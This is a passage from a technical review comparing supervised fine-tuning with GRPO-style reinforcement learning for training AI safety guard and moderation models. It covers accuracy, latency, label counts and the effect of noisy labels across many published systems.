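| Simple reasoning, ordinary loss | 83.63 | 87.37 | 52.61 |
| Two-sided reasoning, ordinary loss | 77.83 | 84.02 | 70.80 |
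| Simple reasoning, new loss | 86.77 | 89.22 | 83.31 |
| Two-sided reasoning, new loss (ARBITER) | 87.09 | 88.87 | 82.16 |

Both kinds of reasoning did worse than no reasoning on every dataset with the ordinary loss, and both did better with the new loss. The new loss seems to account for most of the improvement on these datasets, because simple reasoning beat two-sided reasoning on two of the three. ARBITER's structure helped more on datasets ARBITER had not been trained on.

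These results suggest that some of rationale SFT's poor performance comes from a loss that gives the verdict too little weight, which a developer can fix without reinforcement learning. They don't show that reasoning is worth having, because the researchers did not try the new loss on the model without reasoning. The verdict was only a small part of that model's ordinary loss too, because the model also had to output formatting and evidence phrases. The comparison of the two losses holds the type of reasoning constant, but the experiment did not include reinforcement learning.

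### Better targets against GRPO

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen et al., 2026) compared improved supervised targets with reinforcement learning on the same task. Its guard models read a patient profile with 20 fields and a proposed prescription, check for 17 kinds of risk, and judge the prescription safe only if none applies. Ibuprofen, for example, may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes warfarin.

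The researchers trained 12 models on 3,769 cases and tested them on 729 cases involving drugs that did not appear in training. All 12 began with SFT on rationales from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that had the correct labels. They then trained each SFT model further in two separate ways.

One was "context unrolling", which is also supervised. It adds another epoch of training with the same loss and labels but reorganises the target. The model describes the prescription, states the relevant facts about the drug, and compares them with the patient's details. It then goes through the 17 risks, giving its evidence for each before deciding whether to flag it.

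The other was guided GRPO, in which the model writes eight answers for each case and a set of rules rewards correct verdicts and risk flags. When all eight agree but fall short of the maximum reward, the model has little or nothing to learn from under ordinary GRPO. Guided GRPO therefore replaces the worst answer with a reference answer from the SFT data that earns the maximum. This happened in about 5% of groups, so guided GRPO still relies on supervised targets for some of its hardest cases.

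These are the averages over the 12 models, calculated from the individual results:

| | SFT | SFT, then context unrolling | SFT, then guided GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.6% | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Unsafe prescriptions caught | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe prescriptions flagged | 16.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% |

Khosravi and colleagues say that context unrolling gave the best F1 on 11 of the 12 models, but the recall and false-alarm rates in their main results imply that it was best on eight. Guided GRPO was ahead on Qwen3-4B, Llama-Guard-7B, WildGuard-7B and MedGemma-4B. Context unrolling still did better overall, even though GRPO had about 1,000 additional hard cases to learn from.

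Guided GRPO cut Qwen3-4B's false-alarm rate from 24.6% to 12.9% but raised ShieldGemma-2B's from 15.4% to 40.1%. The reward probably contributed to the over-flagging, because it deducted 1.0 for missing an unsafe prescription and only 0.3 for each false risk flag. A different reward might have produced a better balance.

Only Qwen3-4B shows what the guidance itself added:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Unsafe caught | Safe flagged |
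|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 87.4% | 98.4% | 24.6% |
| One more epoch of the same SFT | 86.3% | 97.9% | 26.3% |
| Context unrolling | 90.3% | 97.1% | 17.1% |
| GRPO without guidance | 87.0% | 93.1% | 19.7% |
| Guided GRPO | 91.5% | 95.5% | 12.9% |

GRPO without guidance was about as accurate as SFT, but it raised fewer false alarms and missed more unsafe prescriptions. Guidance added 4.5 points of accuracy, or about 33 more correct verdicts out of 729. That is a large effect for a change to 5% of the groups, and it would be more convincing if it appeared in other models. The extra epoch of ordinary SFT made the model slightly worse, so additional training alone doesn't explain the benefit of context unrolling.

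SFT and GRPO used the same output format in this study, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. Context unrolling used a different format that requires more systematic reasoning, which may explain its lead over GRPO. GRPO might also benefit from that format, but the study did not combine the two.

Reinforcement learning had a clear advantage on one kind of risk, allergies and adverse reactions. Guided GRPO improved detection of these in all 12 models. On Qwen3-8B, it raised F1 for the category from 43.7 to 68.7, while context unrolling reached only 46.8. These cases can require several steps of reasoning, such as recognising that a penicillin allergy makes a related antibiotic risky. That fits the reply to the direct-supervision argument, since sampling is most useful when the label is clear but the reasoning that leads to it is not.

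### Reasoning without the delay

A model that writes out its reasoning is slow, whichever method trains it. The 8B version of GuardReasoner takes 4.4 seconds per case on a high-end Nvidia H100 processor. A chatbot that waited for such a guard to check each prompt would feel slow, and checking each reply would add another delay.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* introduces CoLaGuard, a model that learns from the same rationales as GuardReasoner but does not write any when it is used. Training begins with ordinary rationale SFT on Llama 3.1 8B, then removes the written reasoning one step at a time. In place of each step, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input, blended with a representation of the words it was most likely to write. By the end, six of these internal steps replace the whole rationale.

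| Model (8B) | Average F1 | Tokens per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, SFT only | 83.77 | 289 | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 83.78 | 13 | 342 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.55 | 4 | 111 ms |

CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner's accuracy and was almost 13 times faster. The two models share a source of training data, so the comparison is a good test of whether the reasoning has to appear as text. Llama Guard 3, which outputs only a label, was faster still but much less accurate. But Meta trained it on different data, so its lower score doesn't show what rationales contribute.

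A better control would be a verdict-only model trained on CoLaGuard's examples. It might do well, because Na found no benefit from rationales in a smaller model. Turning off all six internal steps in the finished CoLaGuard lowered its average F1 only from 83.78 to 80.92, so most of its ability did not depend on them.

LR-Guard, a faster successor to ARBITER, replaces ARBITER's written arguments with 32 special tokens (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). Eight tokens represent the safe case, eight the unsafe case and sixteen the deliberation. The model processes all 32 in a single pass, while CoLaGuard's internal steps must run in sequence.

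Training pushes the internal states at these tokens to resemble ARBITER's states while it reasons. LR-Guard is also trained on the correct labels and on ARBITER's probabilities for each verdict, but training omits those probabilities when ARBITER is wrong. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test data. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, LR-Guard's F1 was 88.00 on AEGIS 2.0 (87.23 for ARBITER), 88.87 on WildGuardMix (89.10) and 83.69 on ToxicChat (82.30).

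| Time per prompt | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt at a time, full output | 9,821 ms | 505 ms |
| One prompt at a time, verdict only | 9,360 ms | 70 ms |
| 50 prompts at a time, full output | 664 ms | 61 ms |
| 50 prompts at a time, verdict only | 558 ms | 25 ms |

LR-Guard spends most of its 505 milliseconds writing the full output, which includes the phrases that made a prompt unsafe. Processing 50 prompts together reduces the time per prompt for both models and narrows LR-Guard's speed advantage from 19 times to 11 times. Islam and colleagues also trained a separate component to reconstruct the written reasoning when a reviewer asks for it. With that component running, a single prompt takes 2.8 seconds, which is less than a third of ARBITER's time.

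Alibaba made a faster version of its guard model by training a model with 0.6 billion parameters to match the 8B model's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than a single correct answer. The smaller model scored 82.5 on user prompts and 84.8 on replies, within a point of the larger one on both, but was about three points behind on multilingual tests.

None of these faster models used reinforcement learning, so supervised training can combine good accuracy with low latency. But the same techniques could also compress the reasoning of a model trained with GRPO. If that worked, a developer could keep GRPO's reasoning gains without making users wait, and Alibaba's main reason for leaving GRPO out would be weaker.

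## The case for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a guard model on written examples and then continue training it with reinforcement learning, usually GRPO. The argument for this order is that each stage makes up for a weakness in the other.

GRPO learns by comparing rollouts for the same prompt, so it learns little when almost every rollout is wrong, as can happen when a task requires an unfamiliar output format. SFT can first show the model the format, the policy and a usable style of reasoning. If that raises the share of correct rollouts from 1% to 60%, the share of groups of eight rollouts that contain both right and wrong answers rises from about 8% to 98%.

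SFT trains the model on text that someone else wrote, but in use the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If every training rationale correctly identifies amoxicillin as an antibiotic, the training data has no example of how to recover after calling it a vitamin. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs, so patterns that lead to wrong verdicts become less likely.

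The need for SFT depends on the task. RSafe learned a simple format through reinforcement learning alone. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard with and without an SFT stage, and also tried a version of the same Qwen model that had already learned to reason. None of the three was best across their five tasks. SFT should matter more when the output has several parts that a general-purpose model would rarely get right together.

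### GuardAdvisor

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* presents GuardAdvisor, a guard model that advises a chatbot instead of blocking prompts. It labels each prompt harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. When it finds a problem, the system adds the explanation to the prompt as a warning, and the chatbot then answers.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and assembled about 200,000 training prompts, roughly half of them harmful. DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations to match the known labels. Most of the data went to SFT, which made the model overcautious. With more SFT data, the model caught more harmful prompts but accepted fewer harmless ones, and its average accuracy barely changed.

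They then ran GRPO on separate data. A language model judged each response and gave a reward of 1 only if the label was correct and the explanation agreed with both the label and a reference explanation. They used a language model because a keyword check had rewarded explanations that contradicted their labels.

The choice of data mattered too. When the harmless prompts in the GRPO data resembled those in the SFT data, the model earned almost perfect rewards in training but got worse at recognising harmless prompts in testing. The researchers therefore added harmless datasets that the model had not seen during SFT, and finally balanced the categories:

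| Training | Accuracy on harmless prompts | Accuracy on harmful prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 68.99% | 97.78% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with one new dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% | 85.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO with seven new datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% | 85.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with new datasets and balanced categories | 95.08% | 85.95% | 90.5% |

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and every error is a wrong label:

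| | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3,070 | 487 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 2 | 14 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 98 | 86 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 15% |

GRPO removes about 2,600 false flags but adds 12 missed harms. That is probably a good tradeoff for a general chatbot, especially since each flag makes GuardAdvisor's system generate a second answer. The SFT version might be better for a service where one missed prompt could do serious damage.

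These figures may slightly overstate GRPO's gain. The test also used a language model as judge, and it failed a correct label if the explanation didn't fit. GRPO had trained the model on almost the same criteria, so part of the gain may come from writing explanations that such a judge accepts.

### Could a new threshold or more SFT have done as much?

A developer can also reduce false flags by raising the threshold on the SFT model. The researchers did not try this, but a rough calculation suggests how far it might go. Assume that the model's scores for harmless and harmful prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The SFT results then place the centres of the curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which determines what each threshold would achieve:

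| Accuracy on harmless prompts | Harmful prompts caught by SFT with a new threshold (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75.24% | 97% | 95.95% |
| 87.53% | 91% | 84.28% |
| 95.08% | 80% | 85.95% |

By this estimate, changing the SFT model's threshold could have removed just as many false flags without further training. GRPO does better only in the final version, where it catches about six more harmful prompts in every hundred. The estimate is not conclusive, because real scores may not follow bell curves, and a model that gives nearly every prompt a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to adjust by changing its threshold. But it shows why the comparison needs the SFT model's results at several thresholds.

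*FlexGuard* (2026) includes a more direct test. Its developers fine-tuned one model on safe-or-unsafe labels and adjusted a threshold on its raw scores. They fine-tuned another on risk scores that a language model had assigned using a rubric. The second model performed substantially better, and GRPO then produced the largest further gain. Adjusting the threshold was not enough to match the better models, although they also learned from more detailed targets.

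The new data could also explain much of GuardAdvisor's improvement. Most of the harmless training prompts are exam questions, trivia, mathematics and everyday instructions, while about 70% of the harmless test prompts come from ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set, which researchers built to test moderation. A model trained to separate exam questions and trivia from harmful prompts could easily learn to flag anything that mentions a risky subject, and SFT on better-chosen harmless prompts might have corrected this.

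*GSPR* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models trained on the same examples with either SFT or GRPO, with no SFT stage before GRPO. Averaged over four test sets, accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe decision was 91.77% with SFT and 92.84% with GRPO. Accuracy on the category of harm was 62.17% with SFT and 79.70% with GRPO.

The small difference on the safe-or-unsafe decision makes it more likely that new data contributed heavily to GuardAdvisor's seven-point gain. GRPO did much better on categories, which is harder to explain because direct supervision should have its greatest advantage when there are many possible answers. GRPO may have taught the model to compare the content with the category definitions, which would help when a test uses unfamiliar categories.

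### RePolicy

Whether an AI agent's action is acceptable often depends on where the agent is working. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to find the relevant policy before judging an agent's actions. The guard reads short descriptions of the available policies, calls a tool to fetch the full text of up to five, and then writes a rationale and a verdict. In one example, an agent emails database passwords to an outside contractor without asking the user. The guard fetches the policy on external messages and labels the behaviour unsafe.

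A model is unlikely to produce this kind of output correctly without demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples, then ran GRPO on 14,425. The verdict accounted for 60% of the reward, fetching the right policy for 30%, and the format for 10%. They shuffled the policies and added decoys so that the model could not rely on a policy's position or number.

These are the F1 scores for detecting unsafe behaviour:

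| Test set | Before training | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | Change from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 75.79 | 97.71 | 99.40 | +1.69 |
| R-Judge | 63.12 | 77.61 | 82.17 | +4.56 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 11.48 | 72.20 | 62.79 | −9.41 |
| ASSEBench | 61.72 | 82.81 | 88.11 | +5.30 |
| HINTBench | 84.58 | 94.10 | 97.23 | +3.13 |
| AgentHazard | 54.11 | 97.25 | 99.20 | +1.95 |
| Average | 58.47 | 86.95 | 88.15 | +1.20 |

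SFT accounted for 28.48 of the 29.68 points gained. Even without GRPO, the small model had a higher average score than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 84.17, the best of the 19 outside models compared.

The average hides how much GRPO's effect varied across the test sets. GRPO raised F1 by an average of about 3.3 points on the five sets that improved, but a drop of more than nine points on OpenAgentSafety cancelled most of that gain. OpenAgentSafety has only 289 records, so its score is less precise than the others, but a drop that large still deserves attention. AgentHazard has no safe records, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on it.

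On OpenAgentSafety, flagging every record would give an F1 of 79.1, because 189 of the records are unsafe. The GRPO version scored well below that, so it must have missed at least 57 unsafe records, however many false alarms it raised. One possible reason is that GRPO made the guard more reluctant to flag. On the researchers' own validation data, false alarms fell from 7.4% to 3.0% of all records, while missed violations fell only from 8.4% to 6.8%. That balance worked well on familiar data but may have suited OpenAgentSafety less.

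Jiang and colleagues also ran GRPO without the policy-selection step. Accuracy on the validation records, which resemble the training data, rose from 84.2% after SFT to 87.8%, but average F1 on the six test sets was 85.83, lower than with SFT alone. With policy selection, the guard did better on both the validation records and the test sets, and the share of validation records for which it chose the wrong policy fell from 8.7% to 1.4%. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the additional GRPO examples, so some of the benefit may have come from training on nearly four times as much data in total.

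### Two systems named AdaGuard

Two unrelated guard models from September and October 2026 share the name AdaGuard. Both apply user-supplied rules and use reinforcement learning after SFT, but their rewards address different problems.

At Capital One, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, wanted a model that reasons only when doing so helps. For each rule, the model predicts whether the case is hard and reasons if it is. Whenever it reasons during GRPO, the training procedure also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two:

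| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

Suppose the model would allow the amoxicillin post without reasoning, but flags it after reasoning that the rule covers gifts. It receives a reward of 1.5. A correct verdict without reasoning receives 1.0, so reasoning earns a higher reward only when it corrects a mistake. A judge model also grades the reasoning and can raise or lower the reward by up to half. A good grade cannot reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or make unnecessary reasoning earn more than correctly skipping it.

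The researchers tested two small models on rules about kinds of harm that they had left out of training:

| Model | Stage | F1 | Rules the model reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | Before training | 74.76 | 21.9% |
| | SFT | 76.51 | 0.4% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8% |
| Nemotron Nano 4B | Before training | 26.75 | 56.2% |
| | SFT | 46.31 | 0% |
| | SFT, then GRPO | 64.52 | 36.3% |

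GRPO added 3.6 points to Gemma and 18.2 to Nemotron. But the SFT models had almost stopped reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of GRPO with that of reasoning. Making the fine-tuned Gemma model reason about every rule raised its F1 on hard cases by seven to nine points, an improvement that doesn't require reinforcement learning.

The special reward saved computation more than it improved accuracy. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed its comparison with verdicts given without reasoning, the Gemma model soon used reasoning for almost every rule and reached an F1 of about 80. With the full reward, it reached 80.0 while using reasoning for 37% of them. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used for, but changed about 17% from right to wrong. The test data came from the same synthetic pipeline as the training data, so the gains may be smaller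 with rules that companies use.

The other AdaGuard judges agents' actions against as many as 100 rules and lists every rule that an agent broke. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained it with SafePO, a variant of GRPO that gives partial credit. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5, the rewards would be:

| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 1.00 |
| 5, 2 (wrong order) | 0.88 |
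| 2, 5, 7 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| No violation | −0.50 |
| Malformed output | −1.00 |

A reward for exact answers alone would score "2" and "no violation" as equally wrong. With partial credit, the model can learn from a group of rollouts that are all wrong, as long as some are closer to the correct answer than others.

SafePO also gives one third of the training signal's weight to the written analysis and two thirds to the verdict, whatever their lengths, much as ARBITER's loss does for SFT. Within each part, it can shift weight between tokens using a separate model that predicts the final reward as the output grows. It gives more weight to tokens that raise this prediction in good answers and to tokens that lower it in bad ones.

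Feng and colleagues compared accuracy before and after SafePO on their own test set and on DynaBench, another benchmark with user-defined rules:

| Model size | Own test, SFT | Own test, SafePO | DynaBench, SFT | DynaBench, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 81.70% | 82.60% | 51.01% | 51.38% |
| 4B | 89.90% | 89.30% | 72.56% | 71.82% |
| 8B | 88.40% | 89.50% | 74.77% | 76.80% |

The largest change is 11 more correct verdicts out of 543, on DynaBench at 8B. At 4B, there were six fewer correct verdicts out of 1,000 on the researchers' own test. Each result comes from a single training run, and differences this small could disappear in another. Feng and colleagues also caution that they scored the SFT models with an older version of their evaluation software, so they don't treat the comparison as a controlled test of SafePO. The comparison provides little evidence that partial credit and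 reweighting produce a better guard than SFT alone, except perhaps at the largest size.

### The usual size of the gain

Reinforcement learning after SFT usually changes a guard's main score by about −1 to +4 points. The average changes for Khosravi and colleagues' medical guards and for most of the tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* fall within that range. Nemotron and GuardAdvisor gained much more, but both had obvious problems after SFT. Nemotron's F1 was only 46, and GuardAdvisor failed on almost a third of harmless prompts. Thorough SFT leaves less for reinforcement learning to correct, so the second stage may add little.

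A small gain in accuracy can still be worthwhile if the model also needs less compute to run. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard model for text, images, video and audio, trained with SFT and then GRPO. A reward for accuracy alone did not shorten the model's outputs, but a reward for correct and concise answers cut them to about 177 tokens. The final models also detected harmful prompts and replies better than the SFT versions.

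The clearest harm came on data that differed from the training set, as with RePolicy on OpenAgentSafety. An incomplete reward can also undo some of what SFT achieved. In *FlexGuard*, GRPO made results worse when the reward covered only the category of harm and not the risk score. The average result can also improve while the errors that matter most to an operator increase, as when GuardAdvisor missed more harms.

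A developer can limit these risks by keeping the SFT model and using it if reinforcement learning doesn't help. Feng and colleagues included the SFT model among the candidates when they chose each final model on separate development data. Their final 4B model was still slightly less accurate than its SFT version on both test sets, so this precaution depends on having development data that resembles the cases the guard will handle.

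## How many labels each method needs, and how good they must be

Expert labels take a long time to produce. At Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues report that growing from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. If reinforcement learning works with the first few hundred labels, a company can have a moderation model for a new policy months earlier.

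### Meta's comparison

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with supervised fine-tuning on different amounts of data, up to tens of thousands of examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model. The reinforcement learning stage used only 661 examples for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3.

Reinforcement learning alone often matched or beat SFT trained on tens of thousands of examples. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT on thousands of examples typically raised R@P90 by another 5 to 15 points. The gain shrank as the SFT data grew into the tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues think that so much SFT ties the model to learned patterns and leaves it less able to try other lines of reasoning. The model may also have fewer mistakes left to correct.

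However, the two methods did not learn from the same examples. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used high-quality examples sampled the same way as their test standard. They don't say where the SFT examples came from or who labelled them. Expert reviewers are unlikely to have labelled them all, because at 300 labels a week they would need more than a year to produce 20,000. The SFT labels probably came from a cheaper source, such as ordinary reviewers or another model, and contained more mistakes.

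Under either method, a few good labels can train a better model than many poor ones. Suppose ordinary reviewers often overlook the words "give away" in the buy-and-sell group's rule. A model fine-tuned on 20,000 of their decisions would learn to allow the amoxicillin post, while one fine-tuned on a few hundred expert labels would learn to flag it. Liu and colleagues do not report a test of SFT on the same 661 examples, which would have shown how much reinforcement learning itself contributed.

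### From 10 times to 100 times

From their results on these tasks, Meta's researchers claim that reinforcement learning needs about a tenth as many labels as SFT, and a hundredth as many with disagreement filtering. The disagreement is between the model's own answers, not between human reviewers.

Qwen3-8B answered each Task 1 example six times, twice at each of three levels of randomness. The researchers called an example "easy" if all six verdicts were correct, "hard" if all six were wrong, and a "disagreement" if the verdicts differed. They then ran GRPO on different subsets:

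| Training examples | Number | F1 (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |

The 61 disagreement examples did as well as the full set. This is consistent with how GRPO learns about the verdict, which is only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues say that removing hard examples consistently improved performance, but removing only those lowered F1 slightly, from 0.87 to 0.86. The model matched its original score only when the easy examples were removed too.

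The paper lists 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples, which add up to 703 rather than 677. If the figure of 601 for the combined set is right, there were 540 easy examples.

The 100-fold figure comes from multiplying two results. Reinforcement learning seemed to need a tenth as many labels as SFT, and filtering cut the number by another factor of 11, from 677 to 61. But the first result is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the second for Qwen3-8B, so no single experiment compares 61 examples with several thousand. The test conditions probably differed too, because Qwen3-8B scored no higher than 0.61 on Task 1 in the experiment on rewards. The researchers also didn't try SFT on the 61 filtered examples, although SFT might benefit from concentrating on uncertain cases too.

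Disagreement filtering could still save a lot of expert time. A developer needs labels to tell easy examples from hard ones, but can find the examples on which the model's verdict changes between runs before anyone labels them. The buy-and-sell group could run a model six times on every recent post and ask its moderator to label only the posts with mixed verdicts.

### The same 500 labels for both methods

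Yaldiz and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal labels. They took 500 random prompts from OpenAI's moderation set and used them for both SFT and GRPO. They tested the models on the remaining prompts, about 1,180, and on XSTest, which neither method had trained on. These are the accuracy figures:

| Test and training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, before training | 82.20% | 74.07% | 81.78% |
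| OpenAI Moderation, SFT | 83.73% | 87.54% | 88.08% |
| OpenAI Moderation, GRPO | 87.80% | 88.98% | 88.81% |
| XSTest, before training | 74.89% | 80.89% | 83.56% |
| XSTest, SFT | 76.00% | 86.22% | 86.78% |
| XSTest, GRPO | 79.78% | 87.78% | 86.22% |

On OpenAI's set, GRPO's lead fell from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 1.4 and then 0.7 (about nine prompts) for the larger ones. On XSTest, the largest SFT model was ahead by two or three prompts out of 450. The GRPO models could reason before answering, so some of their lead may come from reasoning.

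An experiment with a different kind of model gives a rough idea of how many more labels it would take to match these leads. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) fine-tuned Laya, which chooses between named options without writing any text, on tasks that included sorting support requests and judging their urgency. Its accuracy was 79.8% with 564 training examples, 82.7% with 987 and 84.8% with 1,413. On that curve, a gain of 0.7 points takes about 1.2 times as many labels, and a gain of 4.1 points about 2.2 times as many. Moderation may have a different curve, and repeated runs of Laya varied by a point or two. But matching even GRPO's largest lead seems to take far less than a tenfold increase in labels.

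The advantage may disappear when neither model writes out its reasoning. *SanSi* (2026) trained a decision model of this kind twice on the same data, once with an ordinary supervised loss and once with a short supervised warm-up followed by training mainly with a reward. Accuracy was 72.0% with the supervised loss and 71.7% with the reward.

*LightDecision-1* (2026) reports a test of how to divide a fixed supply of labels between the two methods. Accuracy was 88.4% when all the questions with a single correct answer went to reinforcement learning, and 90.4% when 80% of them went to SFT. The developers found that reinforcement learning alone needed more samples to learn those answers. This supports Antunes and colleagues' argument that a known label is most useful when the model is trained on it directly.

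How many labels a model needs also depends on what it already knows. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on between 8 and 2,048 mathematics problems. The Qwen models learned almost as much from 8 problems as from 2,048, but the Llama models needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully. With few problems, the Llama models quickly reached the highest reward by memorising the answers. The researchers attribute the difference to how much mathematics each model had seen before. The results from Meta and from Yaldiz and colleagues all come from Qwen models, so another model might need more labels.

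Reinforcement learning alone works poorly for some moderation tasks. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) includes tests on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labelled for propaganda. The best SFT model had an average F1 of 0.54 across the categories. GRPO without SFT reached 0.332, while SFT followed by GRPO reached 0.597.

### The cost of using fewer labels

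Reinforcement learning replaces some of the labelling with computing. Yaldiz and colleagues trained their SFT models on 500 examples for five passes, processing 2,500 examples in total. They trained their GRPO models on the same examples for 20 passes, generating 32 answers per example on each pass, or 320,000 answers of up to 256 tokens each.

Liu and colleagues needed many rollouts per example to get good results, and their best score on Task 1 came with 64. They also needed large batches, meaning that the model had to process many samples before each update:

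| Effective batch size | R@P90 on Task 1 |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.18 |
| 1,024 | 0.81 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 |
| 4,096 | 0.85 |

They recommend a batch size of at least 1,024. In a separate experiment, performance rose sharply once training had processed about 2.4 billion tokens, then levelled off. At the 4,600 tokens per second per processor they measured on Task 2, processing that many tokens would take about 145 hours on one processor or 18 hours on eight. A company that waits months for expert labels would probably find this time acceptable.

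Judge models add to the computation needed for training. With 64 rollouts for each of 661 examples, a judge must grade about 42,000 answers in every pass through the data, and a rubric may require several checks per answer. Liu and colleagues say the judge's capacity limits how many rollouts they can use.

Tuning can also require labels. Changing the batch size alone can move R@P90 from 0.18 to 0.85, so a developer has to compare several settings on labelled examples that the model has not trained on. These examples may outnumber the 61 used for training. Yaldiz and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test set, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they would on new data.

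### What happens when labels are wrong

A wrong label makes reinforcement learning reward the wrong verdict. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly labels the amoxicillin post "safe", and six of eight rollouts end in the verdict "unsafe". The other two, which end in "safe" on the grounds that nobody is selling anything, each receive an advantage of +1.73, while the six correct ones each receive −0.58. The correct label would have produced the same advantages with the signs reversed, so one wrong label can cancel out a correct label on a similar post.

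If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the average training signal shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original strength. Averaging out the errors then takes roughly this many times as many labels:

1 / (1 − 2ε)²

If 10% of the labels are wrong, training needs 1.6 times as many labels as it would if all were correct. It needs 2.8 times as many if 20% are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the right verdict.

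A similar rule applies to SFT, which allows a rough check on Meta's result. Random errors alone would explain a tenfold difference only if about a third of the SFT labels were wrong. Systematic errors, such as always missing the rule about gifts, could explain it at a much lower error rate because extra labels contain the same mistake.

The harm from a wrong label also depends on the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "inactive" if the model never gives that answer. No rollout is rewarded for matching it, so the example teaches the model nothing. If the model sometimes gives that answer, the label is "active", and training reinforces the error. Inactive labels are common in mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible, but safety judgment has only two verdicts, so nearly every wrong label is active.

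GRPO gives a confident model some protection against wrong labels. If the model answers "unsafe" in all eight rollouts, a mistaken "safe" label has no effect, whereas SFT would push the model strongly towards the mistake. This may help explain why Meta lost so little by removing hard examples, since some of them could have been mislabelled and so had little effect under GRPO.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm RLVR in practice. Earlier studies reported that models improved almost as much from training on only wrong answers as from training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of the datasets behind that claim and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those, training on only wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy on mathematics than training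 on correct ones, and worked no better than rewarding the model only for correct formatting. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

Rahman and colleagues found that training could tolerate more wrong labels in some settings. Llama's performance on mathematics and Qwen's performance on graph problems got worse once at least half the labels were wrong, but Qwen's performance declined less on subjects it was already good at.

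For SFT, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives results for deciding whether a review is positive or negative, a task with two possible answers like safety judgment. Khan and Misri ran a similar test on Laya. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on the original labels:

| Labels changed at random | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B | Laya |
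|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 12.8 | Gained 1.0 | Not tested |
| 40% | 15.8 | 36.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |

SFT usually tolerated 20% wrong labels, but 40% seriously harmed its performance. None of the experiments trained SFT and RLVR on the same wrong labels, so these results don't show which is more robust. The mathematics results probably understate the danger of wrong labels in moderation. A model trained only on wrong mathematics answers can still learn useful habits such as the answer format, but a moderator trained only on reversed labels would learn to approve harmful posts and flag harmless ones.

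Real labeling mistakes are also less random than the errors in these tests. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the option Laya was most likely to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random errors. Each figure comes from one run, and the researchers caution that their method may exaggerate the gap.

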